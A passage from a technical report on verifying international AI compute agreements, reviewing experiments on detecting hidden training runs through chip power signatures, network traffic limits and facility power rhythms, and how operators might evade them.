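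Ordinary training is too easy to detect to reveal subtler failures, though. It looks so different from declared work that a monitor can flag it even when the threshold has risen too high to catch well-disguised training. After Kimpson added the 18 training windows, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but none of the hardest disguised run. A verifier who tested it only with ordinary training would conclude that it worked. Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training would.

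The check uses a forest so that it needs no examples of disguised training, but when designing such controls, the verifier still has to think up good disguises to test whether the monitor would catch them. The verifier also needs the operator's cooperation to run the controls on the monitored chips.

### What an alarm means

An alarm shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI programs, while the classifier raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged every window of a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every update, so the model never improved. A higher score doesn't make training more likely, because ordinary training, disguised training and non-AI programs all had similar scores.

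Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines an anomaly as an "unusual observable condition" that might result from diversion or misuse, or as another problem that limits the agency's ability to reach a conclusion about a state. A technical report for the agency, *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, notes that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes. Inspectors follow them up to find out which ones matter.

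A single power alarm may be closer to what the glossary calls a discrepancy, which includes a mismatch between an operator's records and what inspectors observe. The operator may be able to explain the alarm, for example as the result of an unannounced software update. Under the glossary, a discrepancy that follow-up doesn't resolve is a possible anomaly, and so is refusing inspectors access they are entitled to.

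The same approach could work for AI clusters, but an agreement would have to specify what inspectors may see after an alarm. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could review the relevant code to decide whether the operator broke the rules or the reference needs updating. An operator that accepted the check to keep its code private might then have to reveal some of it whenever an alarm had no other explanation.

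### The same problem with warheads

Arms control researchers have faced a similar difficulty, because inspectors may need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead without learning how the warhead is built. Yan and Glaser describe two approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. One tests for agreed properties, such as more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The other compares the item's radiation with a template recorded from a reference warhead. A classifier that looks for properties of training resembles the first approach, and the declared-work check resembles the second.

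According to Yan and Glaser, the template approach is generally considered harder to cheat and best suited to large numbers of identical items. By analogy, the declared-work check should work best on a cluster where thousands of chips serve the same model. The most fundamental problem with templates is making sure that the reference warhead is genuine, because if a state supplies a fake, later fakes will match it. One remedy is for inspectors to choose it at random from the warheads deployed on missiles or held in the arsenal.

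Random selection helps less with chips than with warheads, because an operator can change what a chip is running within moments, while a warhead's design stays the same after inspectors select it. The verifier could choose which chips to record, and when, but would still have to confirm what they were running at the time.

Warhead inspection is a more encouraging precedent for protecting secrets. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that a template system at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant, has confirmed the identity of plutonium components in containers since 1994. A later version needs only 16 numbers per measurement, and experiments have shown that template matching can work without revealing classified information. Kimpson's check similarly reduces about a million current readings to 25 numbers per window. A sealed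 device could calculate these numbers and delete the raw recording, but nobody has tested how much they would reveal about the model or its users.

### Access and changing workloads

This check requires an exception to low access, because somebody has to see enough code to confirm what is running during the recordings. The exception would be temporary, but Scher and Thiergart consider the security risk substantial. They suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limits on communication with their home country. If AI develops quickly, the secrets they learned could be out of date within months or a couple of years. It is still unclear how much access inspectors would need to be sure that the code they reviewed was the code running on the chips.

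Operators could at least keep sensitive data out of the recording sessions by using harmless prompts. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to have much the same signature whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity. This needs testing, because Bhalachandra and colleagues found that the numbers a chip multiplies also affect its power draw. Baker and colleagues propose recording the declared work on the verifier's own chips. Those signatures would then have to match the same work on the operator's chips, and Kimpson did not test whether they do.

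A real operator would also have much more to declare than one small model. Serving software, model size and the number of simultaneous users could all affect the signature. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to code again for each new type of workload with its own signature. Kimpson recorded decode five times over four days, for about 15 minutes each time. Four such sessions for each of 50 workloads would take about 50 hours of recording, not counting any repeats after updates. That may be manageable if one reference works for every chip of the same model, but it would be impractical if each of 100,000 chips needed its own. Kimpson used only one chip, so the experiment doesn't show which is the case.

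Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic because they expect a large share of AI chips to run a small number of popular models. But a longer list of declared workloads would give anyone hiding a training run more patterns to imitate. Kimpson did not test whether the margin, already thin, would be enough with a longer list. Frequent updates would also make monitoring harder, because a new workload could keep the alarm on until inspectors recorded it.

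Permitted training is a greater problem. An operator allowed to fine-tune small models would have to include fine-tuning in the reference, and Kimpson's contamination test shows that this can prevent the check from detecting other full fine-tuning. The check would then be unlikely to distinguish a permitted run from a longer, prohibited one. The check is better suited to chips that the operator declares will do no training, such as the inference-only pods in Lucid's design.

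## Experiments on small clusters: limiting and metering network traffic

An inference-only pod also needs a working limit on its network traffic, and the caps discussed so far come from calculations. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype, published in July 2026, to test whether the predicted gap between training and inference traffic appears on real hardware. The prototype mainly measures traffic and raises alarms, and they used its readings to propose a cap.

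### Two nodes and one cable

The test cluster had two nodes from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips and 160 GB of chip memory. A single 100 Gbps Ethernet link connected the nodes and could carry 12.5 GB per second in each direction. At 40% utilisation, these four chips would need more than 60 years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

A small program on each node read the network counters and sent the readings to a central database every 15 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mostly looked at five-minute averages.

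The training experiments involved fine-tuning two language models across both nodes, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mixtral with 3.7 billion parameters. Each chip stored only a slice of the model, so the nodes had to exchange parameters during every forward pass and gradients after every backward pass. The inference experiments involved answering text prompts with Llama 2 70B, generating images with Stable Diffusion XL and making five-second videos with Wan2.2.

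| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Loading a model for inference | Briefly above 1 MB/s |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Text answers | About 10 KB/s |

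Ordinary training produced at least 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference. The ratio was much smaller for images, between 1,400 and 4,300. Video caused less traffic than images because each clip takes so much computation that the chips rarely have anything to send.

From these runs, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed two alarm thresholds, 1 MB per second and 2 GB per hour. They also concluded that a hard cap of 1 MB per second would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time. They don't report completion times under the cap, but we can estimate one from their traffic totals. The ordinary training run they compared with low-communication training sent more than 10 TB, which would take about 116 days at 1 MB per second, compared with about an hour and a half at the 2 GB per second they measured.

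The thresholds allow little image traffic. At the measured peak of 700 KB per second, with one request every two seconds, each image accounts for about 1.4 MB, so the cap would allow only about 0.7 images per second. An hour at that peak would total 2.5 GB and set off the volume alarm. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend fitting the limit to each cluster's work. They chose their thresholds largely from graphs of the same runs, so the experiment does not provide a false-alarm rate for work outside those runs.

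### Loading a model breaks the limit

In the prototype, loading a model's weights pushed traffic above 1 MB per second at the start of the inference runs. The spike was short because nothing limited the traffic. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB, which the Ethernet link could in theory deliver in 11 seconds. With a hard cap of 1 MB per second, loading would take 39 hours.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this a small problem and suggest several solutions, including an exception for infrequent bursts. Someone could use such an exception for low-communication training. In their test, this training generated about 100 GB of traffic in total, less than loading the 70-billion-parameter model once. A rule based on volume alone that allowed the model to be loaded would therefore also allow the training.

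A separate limit on outgoing traffic would help. Scher and Thiergart propose setting the input and output limits according to what the operator says the pod is doing. For example, a pod that generates long text answers could work with a very low output limit, while an image service would need a higher one.

### The low-communication test

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried to evade their own monitor by training with DiLoCo. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough for each node to train a full copy, so the nodes needed to exchange updates only once every 500 steps. This reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still flagged the run because the exchanges caused traffic spikes thousands of times higher than normal text traffic.

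A hard cap of 1 MB per second would have been less effective than the alarm. Sending 100 GB at that rate takes about 28 hours, so the cap would have delayed this small run by roughly a day.

The result also applies only to a basic version of DiLoCo. Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not report compressing the updates, and an uncompressed update would be about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, or eight times the hourly allowance. The roughly 150-fold compression that Covenant-72B achieved would shrink each update to about 107 MB, so 18 would fit within the hourly allowance. The test therefore shows that a simple monitor can catch infrequent exchanges of large updates, but not that it would catch the compressed training that people have already used on much larger models.

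### Why total volume is the better alarm

A network counter keeps a running total of every byte that passes. The difference between two readings includes everything sent in between, even a burst that lasted a few milliseconds, so an alarm based on total volume will count the burst.

The prototype's alarm checked the momentary traffic rate every 15 seconds and went off only if the rate was above 1 MB per second. It could miss a gradient exchange that began and ended between readings, and a harmless burst during a reading could cause a false alarm. More frequent readings would help, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that a monitor with millisecond precision would be hard to build and could make adoption much more expensive.

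Counting volume need not delay the alarm much when traffic is far above the allowance. Ordinary training at 2 GB per second uses up the hourly allowance in one second, so the next reading reveals it. Traffic slightly above the allowance takes most of an hour to detect. A hard cap slows the data as they pass, so it works even if sampling misses a burst.

### Who reports the numbers

The prototype came with a three-step protocol for using the monitor:

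1. The operator and the verifier agree on a limit. The default is 1 to 10 megabits per second (125 KB to 1.25 MB per second) between nodes, and an operator who can show that its inference needs more may negotiate.
2. The operator installs monitoring software supplied by the verifier and sets up live or periodic reports. It also vouches that the software covers every link between nodes and that nobody has altered the readings.
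3. The verifier checks that traffic between every pair of nodes stayed below the agreed thresholds.

The protocol places little burden on an honest operator. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that deploying simple monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks and no new equipment. The reports contain traffic volumes but no content. Companies already have a reason to limit outgoing data, because doing so makes model weights harder to steal. Anthropic's security measures include such limits.

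But the second step depends on the operator's honesty, because the software supplied by the verifier runs on the operator's machines, and the operator controls everything between the network counter and the report. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable" and say an average developer could easily hide violations. Their detection results, like those for chip telemetry, therefore assume accurate readings. They present the software version as a way for companies within one country to build confidence, and say it is not ready for production.

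The protocol allows for a stronger version in which security hardware authenticates the readings. That would make forgery harder, but the verifier would again have to trust security features inside the operator's machines. Even a genuine reading from one network card does not rule out a second card.

### Moving the limit into separate hardware

A limiter on separate hardware would not depend on truthful reports from the operator's servers. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the hardware engineering firm Amodo prototyped one in 2026 using data processing units (DPUs). A DPU is a network device with its own processor, so it can apply rules to traffic independently of the server's main processor. Amodo limited the bandwidth of each tray, a server that slides into a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the prototype succeeded, but they don't state the bandwidth cap, report traffic measurements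 or describe any attempts to bypass the limiter.

Amodo's overview of its work, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, covers network taps, power analysis and memory wipes but does not mention the limiter. *Fides*, an anonymous open-source project, reports second-hand that Amodo graded work on "New TAP types & bandwidth limits" as not started, though the grade may refer to production equipment rather than a prototype. Amodo's work so far suggests that engineers can build such a limiter, but provides no evidence of how well one would withstand an operator trying to defeat it.

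Commercial hardware is becoming better suited to limiting network traffic. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks are the first in which the DPU controls all network traffic in and out of each compute node. Administrators set the rules through a separate port, and the network cards enforce them. Nvidia built this for cloud companies that want to keep their customers' traffic apart, so the cloud company sets the rules and the customers are the ones who might break them. If the cloud company is the one being inspected, a verifier would need to control the administrators' port and be able to check the DPU's firmware.

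The chips in such a rack also communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip network, which bypasses the DPU. A DPU in each tray can therefore restrict traffic into and out of the rack, but it does not separate the trays from one another, so the capped pod is still the whole rack.

Rival states may also disagree about who should make the limiter. Lucid Computing suggests that each side could build its own device and install them in series. All traffic would pass through both, so neither side could secretly raise the limit. But either side could still interrupt the service, and the operator would have to accept a rival's equipment on its network. Limiters are simpler than devices that record content because they only need to measure throughput. For comparison, Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps inside a data centre would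 add 0.2 to 1.5% to its total cost.

### From four chips to a production cluster

Production links are much faster than the one in the prototype. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on serving AI agents, describes a standard Nvidia node with eight chips, each with its own 400 Gbps network card. Together, these cards can carry 400 GB per second, 32 times as much as the prototype's link. Nvidia's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists newer links at 800 Gbps.

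Volume alarms should still work with faster links, because a training step has to exchange the same amount of data. Alarms on the momentary rate would become less reliable, because the bursts get shorter. A 16 GB update takes at least 1.3 seconds on the prototype's link, but could take as little as 0.04 seconds on the eight faster cards.

Larger pods would need a higher cap. The prototype's image traffic was about 350 KB per second for each of a node's two chips. At that rate, 72 chips would produce 25 MB per second, which is far above the prototype's cap but within Lucid's cap of 125 MB per second. Newer chips would generate images faster, which would increase the traffic.

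The protocol is harder to apply to models spread over several nodes. Llama 2 70B fitted inside one node of the prototype, so the link between the nodes did not have to carry the model's intermediate results. Scher and Thiergart point out that eight H100s cannot serve Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format. Its weights alone take up 810 GB, and the chips have 640 GB of memory in total. The nodes that serve such a model together need fast links, so the third step of the protocol, which checks every pair of nodes, would flag legitimate work. The verifier would have to ignore traffic inside the pod and measure only what crosses its boundary. The prototype did not test this arrangement.

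The prototype also monitored only the main Ethernet link and the connections inside each node. Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* describes four networks in the company's large clusters: one for computation, one for storage and two for managing the machines. Training updates could travel over any unmonitored network. Even a 1 Gbps management link, slow by data-centre standards, could carry 125 times as much as the prototype's cap.

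Storage needs a rule of its own, because honest inference may use it heavily. *DualPath* describes a separate storage connection of up to 400 Gbps per node, which carries training data, saved models and the KV cache. This cache holds intermediate results from text a model has already processed. For Llama 2 70B, it takes about

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 330 KB

per token: two sets of values in each of 80 layers, with 8 groups of 128 numbers at two bytes each. The cache for a 1,000-token conversation is then 330 MB, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. Fetching it through a 1 MB per second cap would take five and a half minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not include this kind of caching in their tests. An operator would have to keep the cache inside the pod or recompute it, which costs extra chip time.

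They also left out experimental AI work and non-AI uses such as weather simulation. A simulation spread over several nodes may need to exchange data constantly, so a cap that blocks training could also make the simulation impractical. It would then need chips outside the capped area, as would permitted training across several pods.

Lucid plans to build its traffic limiter and put it through a harder test, in which a red team (testers who act as attackers) would try to defeat it at a partner's cluster. Amodo describes Lucid's existing testbed as racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. Its government-funded red team decides what to test and publishes the results, including failures.

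## Simulations and field measurements: training in the power draw of a whole facility

Monitoring every chip or limiting traffic to every pod could put thousands of devices inside an operator's halls. A power meter on a building's supply cable needs much less access. It measures the combined draw of tens of thousands of chips and cannot isolate any one of them, but a large training run makes the draw of most chips rise and fall together. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to detect this pattern. They tested it on simulated readings because they had no measurements from a facility full of training chips. Published measurements from grid companies and AI developers allow a partial check.

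### Where the rhythm comes from

The rhythm is the cycle of computing and exchanging gradients that repeats throughout synchronous training. The simulation bases this cycle on a study of grid stability, *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). One cycle lasts about a second. Computing takes up 55 to 80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. A run's cadence is its number of cycles per second (hertz, Hz), which depends on the model, the hardware and the network. The simulated runs had cadences between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz.

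The cadence also drifts during a run. No chip can start the next cycle until the slowest one has finished, so one overheating chip or congested link slows the whole run. Kimpson and colleagues cite evidence that such problems can reduce training speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. Ordinary power management has a similar effect. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt (MW) data centre where Meta runs about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. When part of the power supply gets close to its limit, Meta's software lowers the power of the chips connected to that part. If any of those chips belong to a large training job, the job's other chips have to wait for them.

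Inference has no shared cycle of this kind. A server generating text adds new requests to its batch and drops finished ones at every step, so its power fluctuations spread over many frequencies.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The detector searches for a faint tone whose frequency drifts, using a technique adapted from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It processes a five-minute recording in four steps.

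The software first computes a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency over time. It cuts the recording into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength *S* of the oscillation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

The spectrogram then becomes a contrast map. For frequency *k* in frame *j*, the contrast is

*L*(*k*, *j*) = ln *S*(*k*, *j*) − ln *M*(*j*)

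where *M* is the median strength in that frame. A contrast of 0 is typical, and a contrast of 1 means that the oscillation is about 2.7 times as strong as the median. Because each frame has its own median, a gradual change in total power does not look like a rhythm.

Next, the software looks for the best path through the map. A path picks one frequency, *k*ⱼ, in each frame. Its score is the sum of the contrasts it passes through, minus a penalty for changing frequency, divided by the number of frames *n*:

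*V* = max { Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − *λ* × Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| } / *n*

The maximum is over all 23^36 possible paths, but a standard algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. With *λ* set to 1, each move to a neighbouring frequency (a step of 0.0625 Hz) subtracts one point from the path's score. A path therefore follows a strong rhythm as its frequency drifts, but gains little by jumping between random peaks.

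Finally, the software compares *V* with a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues simulated many recordings of a facility without the large training run and set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that 1% of them exceeded. One example recording of inference scored 0.73.

A real verifier would need recordings from the facility itself that it knows are free of undeclared training, which raises the same problem as the reference recordings for a single chip. It could instead generate artificial comparison recordings from each observed one.

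### Results on simulated recordings

The simulated facility always ran four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs, which together accounted for a tenth of the peak AI load. The rest went to either one large training run or inference, and the detector had to distinguish between the two.

The tracker detected all 200 training recordings when the cadence was steady or drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. It detected 99% at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. The false-alarm rate was 1% throughout.

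Tests for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency did much worse. The better of two such tests detected 98% of runs when the cadence was steady, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz, because drift spreads the peak over many frequencies and the test no longer detects it.

### The minimum meter

To detect training this reliably, a meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A longer average removes the signal because the rise and fall in power cancel out when a reading covers one full cycle. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages and to 33% with one reading a second.

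Two readings a second are enough only because the simulated meter did not filter out fast changes. At that rate, a rhythm above 1 Hz appears in the data as a slower one, and the tracker detects it at that lower frequency. A meter that filters out fast changes needs about 3.4 readings a second.

The faster, filtered meter is probably the better choice, because other oscillations can also appear at false frequencies. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes an oscillation of 14.7 to 14.8 Hz that came from a data centre's backup power equipment and lasted about two hours. A meter taking two instantaneous readings a second would register it at 0.7 to 0.8 Hz, which is within the range the tracker uses to detect training.

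Suitable instruments already exist. According to NASPI, a North American forum on grid measurement, grid operators widely use phasor measurement units to detect oscillations between about 0.1 and 2 Hz. The units typically report 30 or 60 times a second. A data centre's own monitoring may be much slower. At Meta's site, the power supplies in each rack average their readings over a second and log them every few seconds, so their logs meet neither requirement.

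The wiring and equipment between the chips and the meter also affect detection. Detection hardly changes if they halve the oscillation at frequencies near the cadence, but it falls to between 45 and 63% if they remove 90 to 100% of the oscillation around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz.

### Disguised runs and a full day of monitoring

Kimpson and colleagues then assumed that the operator knew everything about the detector except the random noise in the meter. They simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings in total. The tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of these settings.

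Only one disguise hid a large share of the windows, 55% in its first version and 73% in its second. Neither version slowed the chips, but training a small language model to the same quality took 267% more computation with the first and 93% more with the second. Tuning the training settings for the second version reduced the extra computation to 81%.

On the reference cluster, a model that normally takes 10^26 FLOP and 93 days to train would take about 180 days with the second version and 341 days with the first. The operator would reach a limit set in FLOP just as quickly as before, but with a worse model. These figures may not hold for large models, since the test model had 30 million parameters, about 20,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-R1.

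A real run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine many windows. It cannot simply wait for the first alarm, because a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day. Instead, for each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculated *p*, roughly the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and converted it to

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

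They multiplied these values together as the windows came in and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. A window with a *p* of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise the alarm. An ordinary window with a *p* of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The verifier can check the product at any time without raising the overall false-alarm rate above 0.1%, as long as the windows of an honest facility are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without the large training run, there were three false alarms.

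| Time watched | Runs caught, first version | Runs caught, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

If the whole reference cluster trained one model, it would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 22 hours, so most alarms would come in time. Running the test for longer would not catch many more of the runs it missed. For 25 of the 200 runs using the second version, the evidence did not build up on average, so this test would probably never flag them.

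### Small runs in a large facility

The test is much less informative about a training run that uses only a small part of the cluster. Kimpson and colleagues simulated runs that accounted for as little as a fifth of the load and detected all of them, but the rest of the load came from smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. They did not test a small run in a cluster whose chips mostly serve users.

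A rough calculation suggests such a run might be visible. Suppose 1,000 of the reference cluster's chips train in step while the other 99,000 serve users in independent groups of eight. Swings in step add up fully, so the training run's total swing is 1,000 times that of one chip. The serving groups' swings are independent and partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of groups. If each chip's power swings by the same amount, the total for the 12,375 serving groups is about 8 × √12,375 ≈ 890 times the swing of one chip. The two totals are similar, and the training swing is easier to find because it is concentrated around one frequency. But larger serving groups would fluctuate more, and surges in requests or the cycling of cooling equipment could affect many chips at once.

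### Other loads with a similar rhythm

The tracker detects a rhythm in the power draw, and training is only one possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model, including a repetitive program unrelated to AI, a power controller that switches up and down, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. They tested three classifiers that used more features of the recording than the path score, and each misclassified all five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

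If two loads produce the same power trace, no classifier can tell them apart from the trace alone. Some ordinary inference could cause the same confusion, because a group of servers that only processes prompts, or a large batch of test questions, may repeat the same steps in a regular cycle.

The hardware can add its own rhythms to the power draw. The power controller of a single A100 produced one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers of different chips do not run in step. A verifier could list the known false signals for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. However, the verifier would need access to study the hardware, and might miss real training at a listed frequency.

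Permitted training is a problem here, as it is for the declared-work check. Fine-tuning and small training runs also produce rhythms in the power draw, and the tracker cannot measure how much computation each one involves. If the operator is dishonest, total energy limits that amount only loosely.

### Comparing the simulation with real facilities

Ko and Zhu based their training model on published research and public power data because measurements from the newest data centres were not available. Several operators have since described the power swings in their own facilities.

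*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, shows that the power draw of a large production training job on H100 chips swung between nearly full power and nearly idle, a larger drop than the simulation assumes. Ardestani and colleagues confirm that the swings add up across a whole data centre when most of its chips work on one pre-training job. The cloud company Oracle reports in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* that the same pattern appears at the rack, the data centre and the grid connection, where the swings can reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts. An external meter should therefore be able to detect the swings, unless something smooths them first.

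The frequencies match less well. Most of the oscillation in the H100 job was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, while the tracker searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. Choukse and colleagues report that a cycle can last from less than a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. But a frame must last 100 seconds to cover five 20-second cycles, and a five-minute window fits only five such frames, even if each overlaps the next by half.

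The longest published record, in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026), covers about a year of grid-side measurements of a 100 MW data centre supplied by Dominion Energy, a power company in Virginia. Engineers had noticed swings of 10 to 15 MW just after a power line went out of service and suspected that the grid was unstable, but the record showed that the data centre had been producing swings with the same rhythm before the outage.

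The rhythm changed several times during the year. It was 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and 0.4 Hz about a year later, but the most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, which is below the tracker's range. Each pattern lasted for at least several days. The frequency sometimes drifted continuously and sometimes stayed fixed. This supports following a moving rhythm and shows that a slow one can easily reach a meter outside the building. But Mishra and colleagues do not say what the chips were computing, so we cannot tell from the record whether a training label from the tracker would have been correct.

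The simulation of inference has much weaker support. Ko and Zhu left inference out because they considered it small in scale and assumed it ran on separate equipment, which would not be true of a large cluster declared for serving. Kimpson and colleagues therefore built their own model from published descriptions of serving software and did not check it against measured power. They made its fluctuations large to make detection harder. If real inference has a more regular pattern than the model, though, the actual false-alarm rate could be well above 1%.

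### Why operators smooth their power

Power companies consider the same oscillation in power draw a hazard. If it matches a natural frequency of a long transmission line or a turbine shaft, it can grow and damage equipment. Power plants cannot follow such fast changes. Nvidia says they can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

Power swings can also damage equipment on site. For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen specialists. One described cracks in the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus facility in Memphis and said the facility now has batteries to smooth the swings. Elsewhere, the strain has worn out such batteries within months or even weeks.

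Honest operators therefore have good reasons to remove the signal that a verifier needs. They have several ways to do it:

| Method | Effect on the swings | Cost | Where a meter can still measure them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation on the chip | Can make them disappear from view | Under 3% of performance at Meta, plus energy | No cable carries the unsmoothed load |
| Minimum power level set in the chip | Up to a fifth of the chip's rated power or more can remain | 10.5% more energy in one simulation | Any cable, but the swings are smaller |
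| Energy storage in the rack | Can flatten them | Equipment, space and wear | Inside the rack, on the chips' side of the storage |
| Battery for a row or building | Can flatten them | Equipment and wear | Between the battery and the racks, or on the battery's own cable |

Meta chose to use software that keeps the chips busy with calculations that serve no other purpose and reduces these calculations when they interfere with the real work. Ardestani and colleagues report that it "completely mitigated" the training pulses across the cluster.

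The minimum power level is a feature of the GB200. Choukse and colleagues simulated its highest setting, 90% of the chip's rated power, using the H100 recording. Even at that setting, power can still swing by at least a fifth of the rating, because chips may also briefly exceed their rated power. Choukse and colleagues recommend the rack as the best location for energy storage. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype of rack storage that needs no changes to the training software (*EasyRider*, 2026).

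Meta's result weakens the conclusion that hiding training takes much more computation. An operator who needed 93 to 267% more computation to evade the tracker would have a strong reason not to try. If standard smoothing software has the same effect, the operator would lose only a few per cent of performance, use some extra electricity, and have an innocent explanation for running the software.

Smoothing might not defeat the tracker. One of the eight simulated disguises worked in a similar way, and the tracker detected every run that used it. However, the eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs in the simulated facility kept their normal rhythms, and these may have set off some of the alarms once the main run was quieter. Meta's smoothed power may still contain a rhythm too faint to notice on a graph, but Ardestani and colleagues were not looking for one. Running the tracker on a recording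 of smoothed power would be a simple and valuable test.

### What a rule about smoothing could do

Grid limits allow operators to leave some of the rhythm in place. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a US power company, limits oscillations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW, which is almost 7% of the load of a 150 MW facility. The tracker compares a rhythm with the other fluctuations around it, so it might still detect one well within this limit. An agreement could therefore allow operators to smooth only as much as the grid requires. The amount of smoothing allowed would depend on the size of the facility, because a small one might meet the limit without any.

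If batteries smooth the facility's power draw, the verifier can move the meter instead of restricting the operator. Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring between the battery and the chips, where the power draw still fluctuates. A meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either meter can stay outside the racks if the battery serves a whole row or building.

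Energy storage inside the racks makes power monitoring far more demanding, because a verifier would need a meter in each rack instead of one at each main switchboard. Meta's data centre has 60 main switchboards and, at 36 chips per rack, about 2,300 racks of AI chips. The verifier would therefore need nearly 40 times as many meters, all inside the operator's equipment.

Moving the meter does not counter extra computation or a minimum power level, because these methods smooth the power that the chip itself draws. The agreement would have to restrict them directly, and the verifier would need a way to check that they are off. The restriction should be easiest on clusters declared for inference only, since operators use these methods mainly to smooth the synchronised power swings of training. A load that stays high and flat all night would be one warning sign, because serving normally follows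 daily demand, although an honest operator might also fill the quiet hours with batch work.

Banning smoothing on a cluster where training is allowed could damage equipment or break the grid's rules. It would also achieve little, since the tracker cannot distinguish a permitted run from a prohibited one.

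## Dangerous development that does not look like large-scale pre-training

The rhythm tracker, the bandwidth caps and the draft agreement's main threshold all rest on the premise that dangerous development means thousands of chips training one new model in sync. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the traffic gap between training and inference holds mainly for pre-training that updates all of a model's weights. If developers can make AI more dangerous in other ways, a cluster could pass every check and still contribute to the danger.

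### How developers divide their compute

Even without any restrictions, the training runs that produce released models take up a small part of developers' compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share for three companies. They converted the training FLOP of each released model into dollars, using assumed chip prices and utilisation, and compared each company's total with its spending on research and development (R&D) compute. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed that spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

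| Developer and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, model-generated text for training other models, and models the companies never released. The estimates have wide error margins and measure spending rather than operations. Experiments use chips less fully because jobs fail or wait for one another, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

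Serving customers takes up much of the remaining compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Epoch AI uses press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers.

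If a developer spends half its compute budget on R&D and a tenth of that half on final runs, those runs account for 5% of the total. The absence of a giant training run is therefore weak evidence that a cluster is not contributing to AI development.

### Experiments

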